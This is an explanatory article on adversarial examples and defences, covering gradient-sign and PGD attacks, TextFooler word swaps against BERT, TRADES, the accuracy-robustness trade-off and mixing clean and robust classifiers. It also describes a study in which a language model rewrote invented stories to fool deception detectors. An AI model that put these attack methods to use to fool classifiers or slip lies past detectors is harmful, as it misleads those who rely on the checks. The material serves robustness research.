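# Pairing a clean-data classifier with an attack-data classifier: adversarial training, learned weighting and the detection of deception

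## Classifiers, manipulated inputs and two meanings of deception

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs by the object they show, film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or statements into truthful and deceptive. Developers train one by feeding it labelled examples and adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until its answers match the labels. Classifiers trained on ordinary data can be very accurate, but someone can often make them fail by deliberately making a small change to an input. Training on altered inputs makes a classifier harder to fool but usually causes more mistakes on ordinary ones. Pairing is an attempt to avoid some of those extra mistakes. The designer combines the predictions of one model of each kind and adds a third component that shifts the balance between them when an input looks manipulated.

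The clean-data model is trained on unmanipulated examples, and the attack-data model is trained on manipulated examples, alone or mixed with clean ones. Researchers have developed this pairing mainly on images. Applying it to detectors of lies and false news is harder, partly because "deception" then has two meanings.

### From scores to probabilities

Given an input, a neural network computes one number for each class. These numbers are the logits. They can be positive or negative, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

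pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, and the sum runs over all classes. Suppose a network gives a picture logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for deer. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The confidence margin, which is the highest probability minus the second highest, is 0.42.

Doubling all three logits leaves "cat" on top but raises the margin to 0.75, so a classifier's confidence can rise sharply without changing any of its decisions. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that when the logits are very large, the gradient (the signal showing which changes to the input would raise the error) can round to zero in computer arithmetic. A common attack then fails to find an input that fools the classifier, which appears robust when it is not.

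### Adversarial examples in pictures and in text

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, so that a classifier misclassifies it. If the classifier correctly assigns an input x to class c, an altered input z is adversarial when d(x, z) ≤ ε and the classifier's top class for z is no longer c. Here d is a measure of distance, and ε, the attack budget, is the largest distance allowed.

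The best-known picture of this kind comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. An image network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The three researchers then shifted the picture's colour values by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The same network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees no difference. They computed the shift with a formula they named the fast gradient sign method:

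x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J is the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. θ stands for the network's parameters and y for the correct label. The formula moves each colour value up or down by ε, whichever would increase the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why such tiny shifts matter. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every shift raises the score. The total change is εmn, where m is the average size of the weights and n is the number of input values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so at ε = 0.007 the score rises by roughly 1,050 times the average weight size. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but on this account they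 behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

A word can't be changed by an amount as small as 0.007, so TextFooler, a program introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), swaps whole words. It first deletes each word in turn to find which ones affect the classifier's score most. Starting with the most influential, it looks up as many as 50 near-synonyms for each word, discards those that are the wrong part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much, and tries the rest until the prediction changes. One film review in the data reads: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier reversed its prediction of whether the review was favourable. On film reviews like this one, replacing about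 one word in six reduced the accuracy of BERT, a widely used language model, from 86.0% to 11.5%.

Researchers disagree about whether such swaps preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues had people label original and altered film reviews, and the labels agreed 92% of the time. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attack methods and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Jin's team had people judge whole reviews, where a reader can easily overlook one odd word if the overall meaning is clear, while Hauser's team had people judge individual word substitutions. The stricter, word-level test seems more relevant to lie detection, since changing a single detail can turn a false statement into a true one.

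The dispute also affects what a budget is. For images, ε usually caps the change to any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 1, the common budget of 8/255 allows each value to move by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, and anyone can check whether an attack has kept to it. For text, Jin and colleagues also use ε, but for the minimum similarity between the old and new sentences. Another language model scores that similarity, so the limit is only as reliable as that model.

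### Measuring accuracy under attack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmanipulated test inputs that a classifier gets right. Attacked accuracy is the share it gets right after a particular attack is applied to them. Reports of attacked accuracy always need to name the attack, because a classifier may get many inputs right under a weak attack that it would get wrong under a stronger one. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, they measured lower attacked accuracy than originally reported for all but one. For 13 of the models, the drop exceeded 10%.

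Most of the figures for images come from two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then moves the input back inside the budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used it for both attack and training. AutoAttack, built by Croce and Hein, runs four attacks, three based on gradients and one on random search, and counts an input as correctly classified only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still describes it as a popular benchmark.

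Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients through the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access. TextFooler is a black-box attack because it only submits texts and reads the predictions and confidence scores. Another black-box method is to craft adversarial examples on a substitute model and try them on the target. These examples fool the target surprisingly often, because models trained separately tend to share weaknesses.

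An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker with white-box access can know every parameter and still run a standard attack that ignores how the defence works. If the defence combines two classifiers with a component that shifts weight between them, an adaptive attacker would target that component as well as the classifiers. High accuracy under a standard attack alone is therefore weak evidence that such a system is robust.

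### Two meanings of deception

In the work on images, the deceived party is the classifier, and people who look at the altered panda don't form a false belief about it. In psychology and in ordinary speech, deception means a statement intended to mislead people, such as a false alibi or an invented news story. A lie detector, meaning here a classifier that labels statements truthful or deceptive, is trained partly on lies that people wrote with no thought of classifiers. Its "clean" data therefore contains many lies, and is clean only in the sense that nobody has altered it to fool the detector.

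Both meanings apply when a liar has a statement reworded to get past a detector. Rewording a text so that a detector misjudges it, while keeping the meaning the same, is called adversarial rewriting. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) tested this on short autobiographical stories in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks*. Some participants had written about events they remembered, while others had made up a story to fit a summary of someone else's experience. The researchers asked a large language model to rewrite the invented stories so that they would seem truthful. One invented story began with the writer and "me wife" renting a log cabin in Italy, and in one rewritten version the couple rented "a charming log cabin". When the researchers aimed the rewriting at a simple word-based detector, its accuracy fell to 51%, about the same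 as guessing.

Detecting that a statement has been reworded is different from detecting that it is a lie. An honest witness may ask a language model to tidy up a clumsy account, and a liar may submit a first draft. Kleinberg and colleagues rewrote only the deceptive stories, which was reasonable for testing an attack, but a model trained on such data could learn to treat every polished text as false. Image classifiers have a milder version of this problem, since an attacker can alter a picture of anything.

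### Two models and a gate

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, built the pairing for images. Both models receive the same input, and each produces its own probabilities through softmax. The system then takes a weighted average, class by class:

p(x) = (1 − α) · p_clean(x) + α · p_attack(x)

The mixing weight α is the attack-data model's share, from 0 to 1. The designer can set it once as a constant, or a gate, which is another learned function, can set it for each input. Bai and colleagues' gate is a neural network that they call a mixing network. It takes in intermediate signals from both models and outputs a number between 0 and 1.

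One of their pairs shows why it can be useful to combine the two models. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the clean-data model had an accuracy of 95.28% on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The attack-data model had accuracies of 83.53% and 40.75%. The result also depends on the attack used, as the attack-data model's accuracy was 44.17% under PGD with 20 steps.

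The table shows how the system handles a picture of a cat, first unaltered and then altered to attack the clean-data model. The probabilities and gate settings are invented for illustration, but the confidence margins are close to the averages that Bai and colleagues measured.

| Input | Clean-data model | Attack-data model | α from the gate | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, unaltered | cat 0.99, dog 0.01 | cat 0.90, dog 0.05 | 0.1 | cat 0.98 |
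| Cat, attacked | dog 0.99, cat 0.01 | cat 0.85, dog 0.08 | 0.9 | cat 0.77 |
| Deer, unaltered | deer 0.99, horse 0.01 | horse 0.65, deer 0.22 | 0.1 | deer 0.91 |

For the unaltered cat, any weight gives the right answer. After the attack, the clean-data model gives "dog" a probability close to 1, but the gate detects signs of manipulation and raises α to 0.9, so the system's answer follows the attack-data model. If α had stayed at 0.1, the system would have answered "dog" with a probability of 0.90. An adaptive attacker would therefore try to alter the picture so that it fools the clean-data model and also keeps α low.

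The clean-data model helps with ordinary pictures like the deer, which it classifies correctly and the attack-data model gets wrong, though without much confidence. If every picture were like the cat, the attack-data model would be enough on its own.

### "Ensemble adversarial training" is something else

In machine learning, an ensemble normally combines the predictions of several models, so averaging a clean-data model with an attack-data model produces an ensemble. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method of the same name that trains one model and uses an ensemble as the source of attacks. The method does not combine models at prediction time, so it differs from the pairing, although a reader might well confuse the two because of the name.

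The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains the procedure with a classifier F and three other classifiers, F₁, F₂ and F₃, that the developer has already trained. The developer crafts adversarial examples against F₁, F₂ and F₃ and adds them to F's training data. Adversarial examples tend to transfer, so those that fool the other three are likely to fool F too, and F learns to resist them. In the original method, F also trains on some attacks made against itself. After training, F classifies new inputs alone.

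Attacks were borrowed from other models to avoid a flaw in single-step adversarial training, which takes little compute. Tramèr and colleagues found that a model trained only on its own single-step attacks can reach a low loss without becoming robust. Its loss surface becomes jagged close to the training examples, so a single gradient step points in a poor direction and produces a weak attack. Attacks made on other, fixed models do not weaken in this way as F learns.

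Training with borrowed attacks helped, but only against some attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* compares three ways of training one network design on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Under the worst of a set of attacks transferred from other models, the error rate was 44.4% after ordinary training, 34.5% after single-step adversarial training and 27.0% after training with borrowed attacks. The error rate on clean images rose only slightly, from 19.6% to 20.2%. But borrowing brought no real improvement over single-step adversarial training against white-box attacks that take several steps, and later researchers devised stronger transfer attacks that cut the models' accuracy.

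The procedure produces a single attack-data model. A designer could pair it with a clean-data model and average the two, but its weakness to multi-step attacks makes it a poor choice for the model that must stay accurate when the clean-data model fails.

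## Training the two models, and why one model struggles to do both jobs

Developers usually train the attack-data model on multi-step attacks. It can use the same network design and training images as the clean-data model, but its training minimizes a different loss.

### The two training objectives

Ordinary training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

min_θ E[ J(θ, x, y) ]

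E stands for the average over examples. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. If a model gives a cat picture a probability of 0.67 for "cat", its loss on that picture is 0.40. At 0.99, the loss would be 0.01.

In each training step, the program runs a small batch of pictures, often 128, through the network. It averages their losses and works out, for every parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower that average. It then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average and moves on to the next batch.

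Adversarial training replaces each picture's loss with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{|δ| ≤ ε} J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the alteration. A program can't try every δ, so Mądry and colleagues estimate the maximum by running PGD against the network as it stands:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + s · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The step size is s, and Π stands for the move back inside the budget.

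For CIFAR-10 they set ε to 8/255 and s to 2/255. The program first alters each picture randomly within the budget. It then applies the formula seven times, changing the picture while the parameters stay fixed. Finally it updates the parameters as in ordinary training, but on the altered pictures. These keep their original labels, so a picture of a cat is still labelled a cat even if the network now classifies it as a dog.

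Each use of the formula needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, and so does the parameter update. One step of adversarial training therefore takes about eight times as much computation as an ordinary step. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, put the typical slowdown at more than tenfold, but they also pointed to newer algorithms that avoid most of the extra computation.

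PGD finds a bad alteration, but not necessarily the worst one, which the objective calls for. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test pictures. The runs ended at different alterations with very similar losses, and none had a much higher loss than the rest. This is good evidence that attacks that follow gradients won't find a much worse alteration, though a rare one that such attacks miss could still exist.

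Adversarial training lowered their network's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the resulting network had an accuracy of 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The researchers also computed seven-step attacks on an ordinarily trained copy of the network and tried them on the adversarially trained one, which still classified 86.0% of the pictures correctly. This is encouraging for a pair, because an attack aimed only at the clean-data model may barely harm the attack-data model.

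### TRADES and its trade-off parameter

Zhang and colleagues wanted a direct way to set the balance between clean and attacked accuracy. A classifier can fail on an attacked input for two reasons. Either it already misclassifies the original, or it classifies the original correctly but some input within ε of it falls on the wrong side of a decision boundary. The error under attack is therefore the clean error plus a "boundary error". Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

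min_θ E[ J(θ, x, y) + β · max_{|δ| ≤ ε} D( p(x), p(x + δ) ) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, D measures how far the model's probabilities for the altered picture are from those for the original. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), where p is the list of probabilities for the original picture and q is the list for the altered one. The trade-off parameter is β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ.

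Suppose a model gives a cat picture 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog, and the worst alteration changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33. With β = 6 it is 1.46, almost all of it from the divergence. Zhang and colleagues used β = 6 for their most robust CIFAR-10 model, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on cheaper adversarial training, still uses that value for its comparisons.

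The second term rewards steady predictions whether or not they are correct. A model that gave every picture the same probabilities would have a divergence of zero, so a very large β favours a classifier that has learned nothing. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into intervals of width ε with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every interval correctly makes no clean errors, but an attacker can make it fail every time by pushing the input into a neighbouring interval. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. On this task, TRADES approaches the first classifier as β shrinks and the second as β grows.

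They also varied β on real pictures, using a network of moderate size. On CIFAR-10, under PGD with 20 steps, they measured:

| β | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As β rises, each added point of robustness requires giving up more clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises accuracy under attack by 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5 points and raises accuracy under attack by only 6. The size of the trade-off depends heavily on the task. With the same method on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, clean accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

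TRADES also fixes the balance during training, so a developer who wants a different one has to train another network. Bai and colleagues point out that with a pair of models, the developer can change the mixing weight after training.

### A task on which one model cannot do both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) shows why resisting attacks can lower clean accuracy, using an artificial task on which the conflict is unavoidable. The label is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise, and many weak features. Each weak feature is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +η when the label is +1 and at −η when it is −1.

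With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean lies three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. Together the weak features are more reliable than the strong one, so they are the better choice if only clean accuracy matters.

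If an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.06, twice η, the strong feature drops from 1 to 0.94 and keeps its sign. The centre of each weak feature moves from 0.03 to −0.03, so the average has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. A classifier that relies on the average is almost perfect without the attack and almost always wrong with it. One that relies on the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time in both cases.

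Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of e can have an attacked accuracy of at most 19e on this task, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy is limited to 19% under attack. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A classifier with a 1% error rate can get at most a fifth of these wrong, so when the strong feature and the weak ones disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least four times out of five. The attacker can create the same disagreement on the other 95% of inputs by shifting the weak features until they look exactly like those of the opposite label. The classifier then gets at least four out of five of these inputs wrong, which leaves it correct on at most 19% of all inputs.

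More training data would not change this, because the conflict lies in the task. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) gives a variant in which the best clean classifier reaches 94.4% accuracy, while one that is equally accurate with and without an attack reaches 88.0%. The example is meant to show the value of keeping both kinds of feature, and a pair keeps both by giving each kind its own model.

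### Whether pictures are like that task

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that they are not. They defined the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any one colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and searched four image collections for the closest pictures with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest two such training pictures were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. In SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094 after they excluded three duplicate or noisy pictures out of 73,257.

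If all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is provably perfectly accurate and also withstands every alteration smaller than r. The proof constructs a classifier that measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2r from every other class. Altering it by less than r keeps it within r of the cat class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still answers "cat".

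A developer can't build this classifier, because it needs the distance to every possible cat and the training set contains only some of them. A practical version compares an input with the nearest training pictures, but according to Bai and colleagues, it gets only about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right.

The distance measurements are also weaker evidence than they seem. Inputs sampled from the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test, even though no classifier for that task can do well on both clean and attacked inputs. With 10,000 random features, two inputs will almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, while the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.06. Yang and colleagues note that the bell curves in that task overlap, so its classes are not truly separated, but a finite sample would not reveal the overlap.

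Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, give a better argument for the same conclusion. People can't see alterations within the usual budgets, so they classify an altered picture as well as the original. Human vision is therefore both accurate and robust, a point Tsipras and colleagues had already discussed. On some benchmarks people are less accurate than the best networks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, a robust classifier can match human accuracy, but the last few percentage points above that level may still depend on features that an attacker can reverse.

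### How limited data produces a trade-off

The two accounts differ on whether more training data would help. On the artificial task, the conflict between clean and attacked accuracy remains no matter how many examples are added. If the real difficulty is that networks learn robust rules poorly from too few pictures, more pictures should raise both accuracies together.

Yang and colleagues found signs of the second problem, poor generalization to new data. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images when they were clean and about 93% under ten-step PGD. On new images, the figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. With ordinary training, clean accuracy fell much less, from 100% on training images to 93.8% on new ones. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that work on new data,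 and stresses how much the amount of training data matters.

If memorising is part of the problem, methods that discourage it should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Adding it to TRADES at β = 6 raised attacked accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.6% to 52.3% and barely changed clean accuracy. Adding it to plain adversarial training raised clean accuracy by nearly 2 points but slightly lowered attacked accuracy. These gains are modest, and clean accuracy stayed well below the 93.8% of ordinary training.

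Extra examples with correct labels can harm a model. Raghunathan and colleagues show how with a small linear model, which multiplies each of three input values by a weight and adds the results. Suppose the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0. The only training example has the input (0, 0, 1), so it determines the third weight but not the first two. Among all the weights that fit the data, the training method picks those with the smallest sum of squares, so it sets the first two to 0.

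A second training example has the input (1, 1, 0) and the correct answer 1. Fitting it requires the first two weights to add up to 1, and the choice with the smallest sum of squares is 0.5 for each. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but makes the second, which was exactly right, wrong by 0.5. If the second input value has more than three times the variance of the first, adding this example makes the model's predictions worse on average, even though both training examples are correct.

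An adversarial example can do the same kind of damage. Its label is correct, but the network has to change its fitted function to accommodate it, and where data are sparse, that change can worsen predictions elsewhere. Enough data constrain the function tightly, and the damage disappears. Consistent with this, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the clean-accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrank as they added labelled images.

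Tsipras and colleagues had found, by contrast, that with very small training sets adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, and began to reduce it only as the set grew. The two findings are compatible if the gap first widens and then closes as training data is added. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which this happens, provided the alterations are small.

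They also tested a remedy, robust self-training. The developer first trains an ordinary model on the labelled pictures and uses it to label a large collection of unlabelled ones. The developer then trains a second model adversarially on both collections. The clean-data model thus acts as a teacher for the attack-data model. For linear regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the procedure, given unlimited unlabelled data, removes the trade-off completely. On CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and PGD with 20 steps as the attack, it removed part of it:

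| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Extra pictures raised both accuracies, as the limited-data account predicts, but they also helped the ordinary model. The fair comparison for 91.8% is therefore the ordinary model's 96.4%, and the gap narrowed from 7.9 points to 4.6.

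### How large the gap is now

Later researchers extended the idea by generating training pictures instead of collecting them. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) used TRADES to train a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and learns how the patches relate. They trained it on a mixture of real CIFAR-10 pictures and 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

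Wu and colleagues' largest model reached a clean accuracy of 95.76% and an accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack at the standard budget of 8/255. The leading entry they took from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that compares robust models under standardised attacks, had a clean accuracy of 93.27% and an attacked accuracy of 71.07%.

In one experiment that bears directly on the dispute, they trained a smaller transformer with different shares of generated pictures and tested it against a 40-step PGD attack. Trained only on real pictures, it had a clean accuracy of 77.2% and an attacked accuracy of 56.9%. When 90% of the training pictures were generated, these rose to 94.4% and 73.8%, a gain of about 17 points each. Transformers need unusually large amounts of data, so other designs might gain less, but both accuracies would be unlikely to rise this much if the pictures themselves forced a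 trade-off between them.

With so much data, β also mattered less. Wu and colleagues found that raising it from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.1 points. Beyond 3, both accuracies fell. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiments, raising β had continued to improve robustness at least slightly.

Robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures how much clean accuracy robust models lose, lists ordinary reference models with 99.44% on CIFAR-10 and 92.12% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The model of Wu and colleagues is 3.7 points lower on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-100 model has 82.45% clean accuracy, which is 9.7 points lower, and only 44.07% under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, one of the robust models in *VanillaBench* has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% under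 AutoAttack, with an attack budget half as large.

Differences in network design could account for some of these gaps. *VanillaBench* also compares robust models with ordinary models of the same design and still finds a substantial penalty. But its CIFAR-10 models had accuracies of 27% to 64% under attack, so the comparison doesn't include any model as strong as Wu and colleagues'.

The evidence from images supports the main point made by Yang, Raghunathan and their colleagues, that much of the trade-off came from limited data and the training methods. The trade-off has shrunk as both improved, but whether it can disappear is still unknown. The case for pairing the models now depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, adding a clean-data model to the best attack-data models could recover fewer than 4 points of accuracy, while on CIFAR-100 it could recover more than twice as much.

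### Ways to make the pair

The simplest design uses two separate networks. Bai and colleagues start with finished clean-data and attack-data models, and can replace either without retraining the other. This is useful because the best ordinary classifiers get much of their accuracy from pre-training on very large datasets, while the benefit of pre-training for robust models is less well understood. A single network that does both jobs may have to give up one of these advantages.

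Separate training is also easier on hardware. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, note that training several networks at once means holding all of them in GPU memory and often passing information between them. Training both models together, so that they learn to work as one system, has other benefits but demands more of the hardware.

Using two networks adds work at prediction time, because every input has to go through both. A designer can reduce this by sharing most of one network, as in AdvProp, a training method for image classifiers. AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked pictures and shares all the other parameters. Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network according to their average and spread in the current batch. Attacked pictures produce signals with a different average and spread, so one set of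 layers fits neither kind of picture well. AdvProp is designed to raise accuracy on clean pictures and drops the set for attacked pictures after training, but a designer who wanted a pair of classifiers would keep both sets.

The extra layers take up very little memory, but getting both predictions still takes two passes because the layers sit throughout the network and change the signals at every stage. Separate output heads need less computation, since a single body processes the picture once and two small final layers turn the result into two sets of probabilities. However, the body then has to supply features for both heads, which brings back the problem of making one network serve two purposes. An attack that disturbs the shared features may also mislead both heads at once.

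The attack-data model itself can train on attacked pictures alone, as in the work of Mądry and colleagues, or on a blend. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, used a blended loss:

J(θ, x, y) + ρ · J(θ, x̃, y)

Here x̃ is the attacked version of x, and ρ sets how much it counts. They gave both terms equal weight and trained for 500,000 steps on CIFAR-10, but their adversarially trained models still lost roughly 10 points of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also saw clean accuracy fall, even when they included clean pictures in each batch. Including clean pictures in training is evidently not enough to preserve what a network would have learned from clean pictures alone.

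The table compares the options, with computation measured in multiples of one ordinary training step or one ordinary prediction. Its figures apply to networks of equal size and attacks of seven to ten steps.

| Construction | Cost of a training step | Cost of a prediction | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, attacked pictures only | 8 to 11 | 1 | Fell from 95.2% to 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues |
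| One model, blended loss | 9 to 12 | 1 | Fell by about 10 points for Grefenstette and colleagues |
| Two separate networks | 9 to 12 for both | 2 | Clean-data model keeps its full accuracy |
| Shared network, separate normalisation | 9 to 12 | 2 | Depends on how well the shared parameters suit both kinds of picture |
| Shared network, two heads | 9 to 12 | About 1 | Depends on how well the shared body suits both heads |

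Generating the attacks takes nearly all of the training compute. A developer who already has an attack-data model can train a clean-data model of the same size with about a tenth of the compute used for the first, or skip that training if a suitable pre-trained classifier is available. Running both models on every input takes extra compute for as long as the system is in use.

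## Combining the two models with a fixed weight

Once both models exist, the designer has to choose α, the attack-data model's weight in the average (1 − α) · p_clean(x) + α · p_attack(x). *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (Bai, Anderson and Sojoudi, 2023) uses the same α for every input.

### Why the weight is a constant

The formula grew out of locally biased smoothing, an earlier method of Anderson and Sojoudi for problems with two classes. That method takes an ordinary classifier's score and pushes it towards the answer of a more robust classifier. It pushes harder where the ordinary classifier's gradient is steep, on the theory that a steep gradient marks an input where small changes matter. The robust classifier was a nearest-neighbour rule, which is far too inaccurate for pictures, so Bai and colleagues replaced it with an adversarially trained network.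 For many classes, the general version is:

sᵢ(x) = ( gᵢ(x) + γ · Rᵢ(x) · hᵢ(x) ) / ( 1 + γ · Rᵢ(x) )

Here gᵢ and hᵢ are the outputs of the clean-data and attack-data models for class i, and γ sets the overall influence of the attack-data model. R represents how far to distrust the clean-data model on this input. Bai and colleagues tried setting R to the constant 1 and to each of three quantities computed from gradients. The constant gave the best combination of accuracy on clean and attacked inputs. When R = 1, the expression reduces to the weighted average above with α = γ / (1 + γ), so γ = 4 corresponds to α = 0.8.

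A constant weight did better than one based on the clean-data model's fragility. Bai and colleagues suggest that the gradient is a poor measure of fragility because it describes the model at a single point, and a network can be flat at one input and steep a short distance away. An attacker can also search for altered inputs at which the gradient is small, and the formula would then give the clean-data model a high weight where it is wrong. A weight that varies by input therefore needs a better signal than the size of the gradient.

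### Why probabilities and not logits

A designer could also average the logits and then apply softmax, but logits have no upper limit, so a model with a small weight can still determine the answer. Suppose an attacked picture of a cat gets logits of 3 for cat and 0 for dog from the attack-data model, and 0 for cat and 40 for dog from the fooled clean-data model. With α = 0.9, the averaged logits are 2.7 for cat and 4.0 for dog, so the system answers "dog" despite the fooled model's weight of only 0.1. Raising α to 0.95 would fix this case, but an attack that pushed the clean-data model's dog logit to 400 would make the system answer "dog" again.

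Averaging probabilities limits the damage because the fooled model can give "dog" a probability of at most 1, which adds at most 0.1 to the mixture. The attack-data model's logits correspond to probabilities of 0.95 for cat and 0.05 for dog, so the mixture gives about 0.86 to cat and 0.14 to dog.

Experiments support the argument. Bai and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging on three pairs of networks, which differed in design, in how the attack-data model was trained and in the distance measure used for the attack. Averaging probabilities gave the better trade-off for all three pairs. With a well-chosen α, each mixture had half the clean error rate of its attack-data model and kept 80% of that model's attacked accuracy.

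In practice the system outputs the logarithm of the averaged probabilities, which doesn't change the order of the classes or the prediction. Most attack programs take logits as input and apply softmax themselves. If they were given raw probabilities, they would apply softmax a second time and turn 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27. This would distort the gradients they follow and could make the mixture look more robust than it is.

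### The margin lemma

Even if the clean-data model is completely fooled, the mixture can still give the attack-data model's answer. Bai and colleagues proved that it does so throughout the attack radius if the attack-data model's weight, α, is at least 1/2 and its confidence margin is at least (1 − α)/α for every alteration within that radius.

Let y be the class that the attack-data model prefers and i any other class. The mixture's lead of y over i is the difference between its probabilities for the two classes:

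lead = (1 − α) · (clean-data lead of y over i) + α · (attack-data lead of y over i)

1. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the clean-data model's lead cannot be lower than −1. Its term contributes at least −(1 − α).
2. The attack-data model's lead over class i is at least its margin m, because no other class does better than its runner-up. Its term contributes at least αm.
3. The mixture's lead is therefore at least αm − (1 − α). This is zero or more whenever m is at least (1 − α)/α.

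At exact equality the two classes may tie, so the margin should be slightly larger in practice. The required margin falls quickly as α rises:

| α | Margin the attack-data model must keep |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 0.70 | 0.43 |
| 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1.00 | 0.00 |

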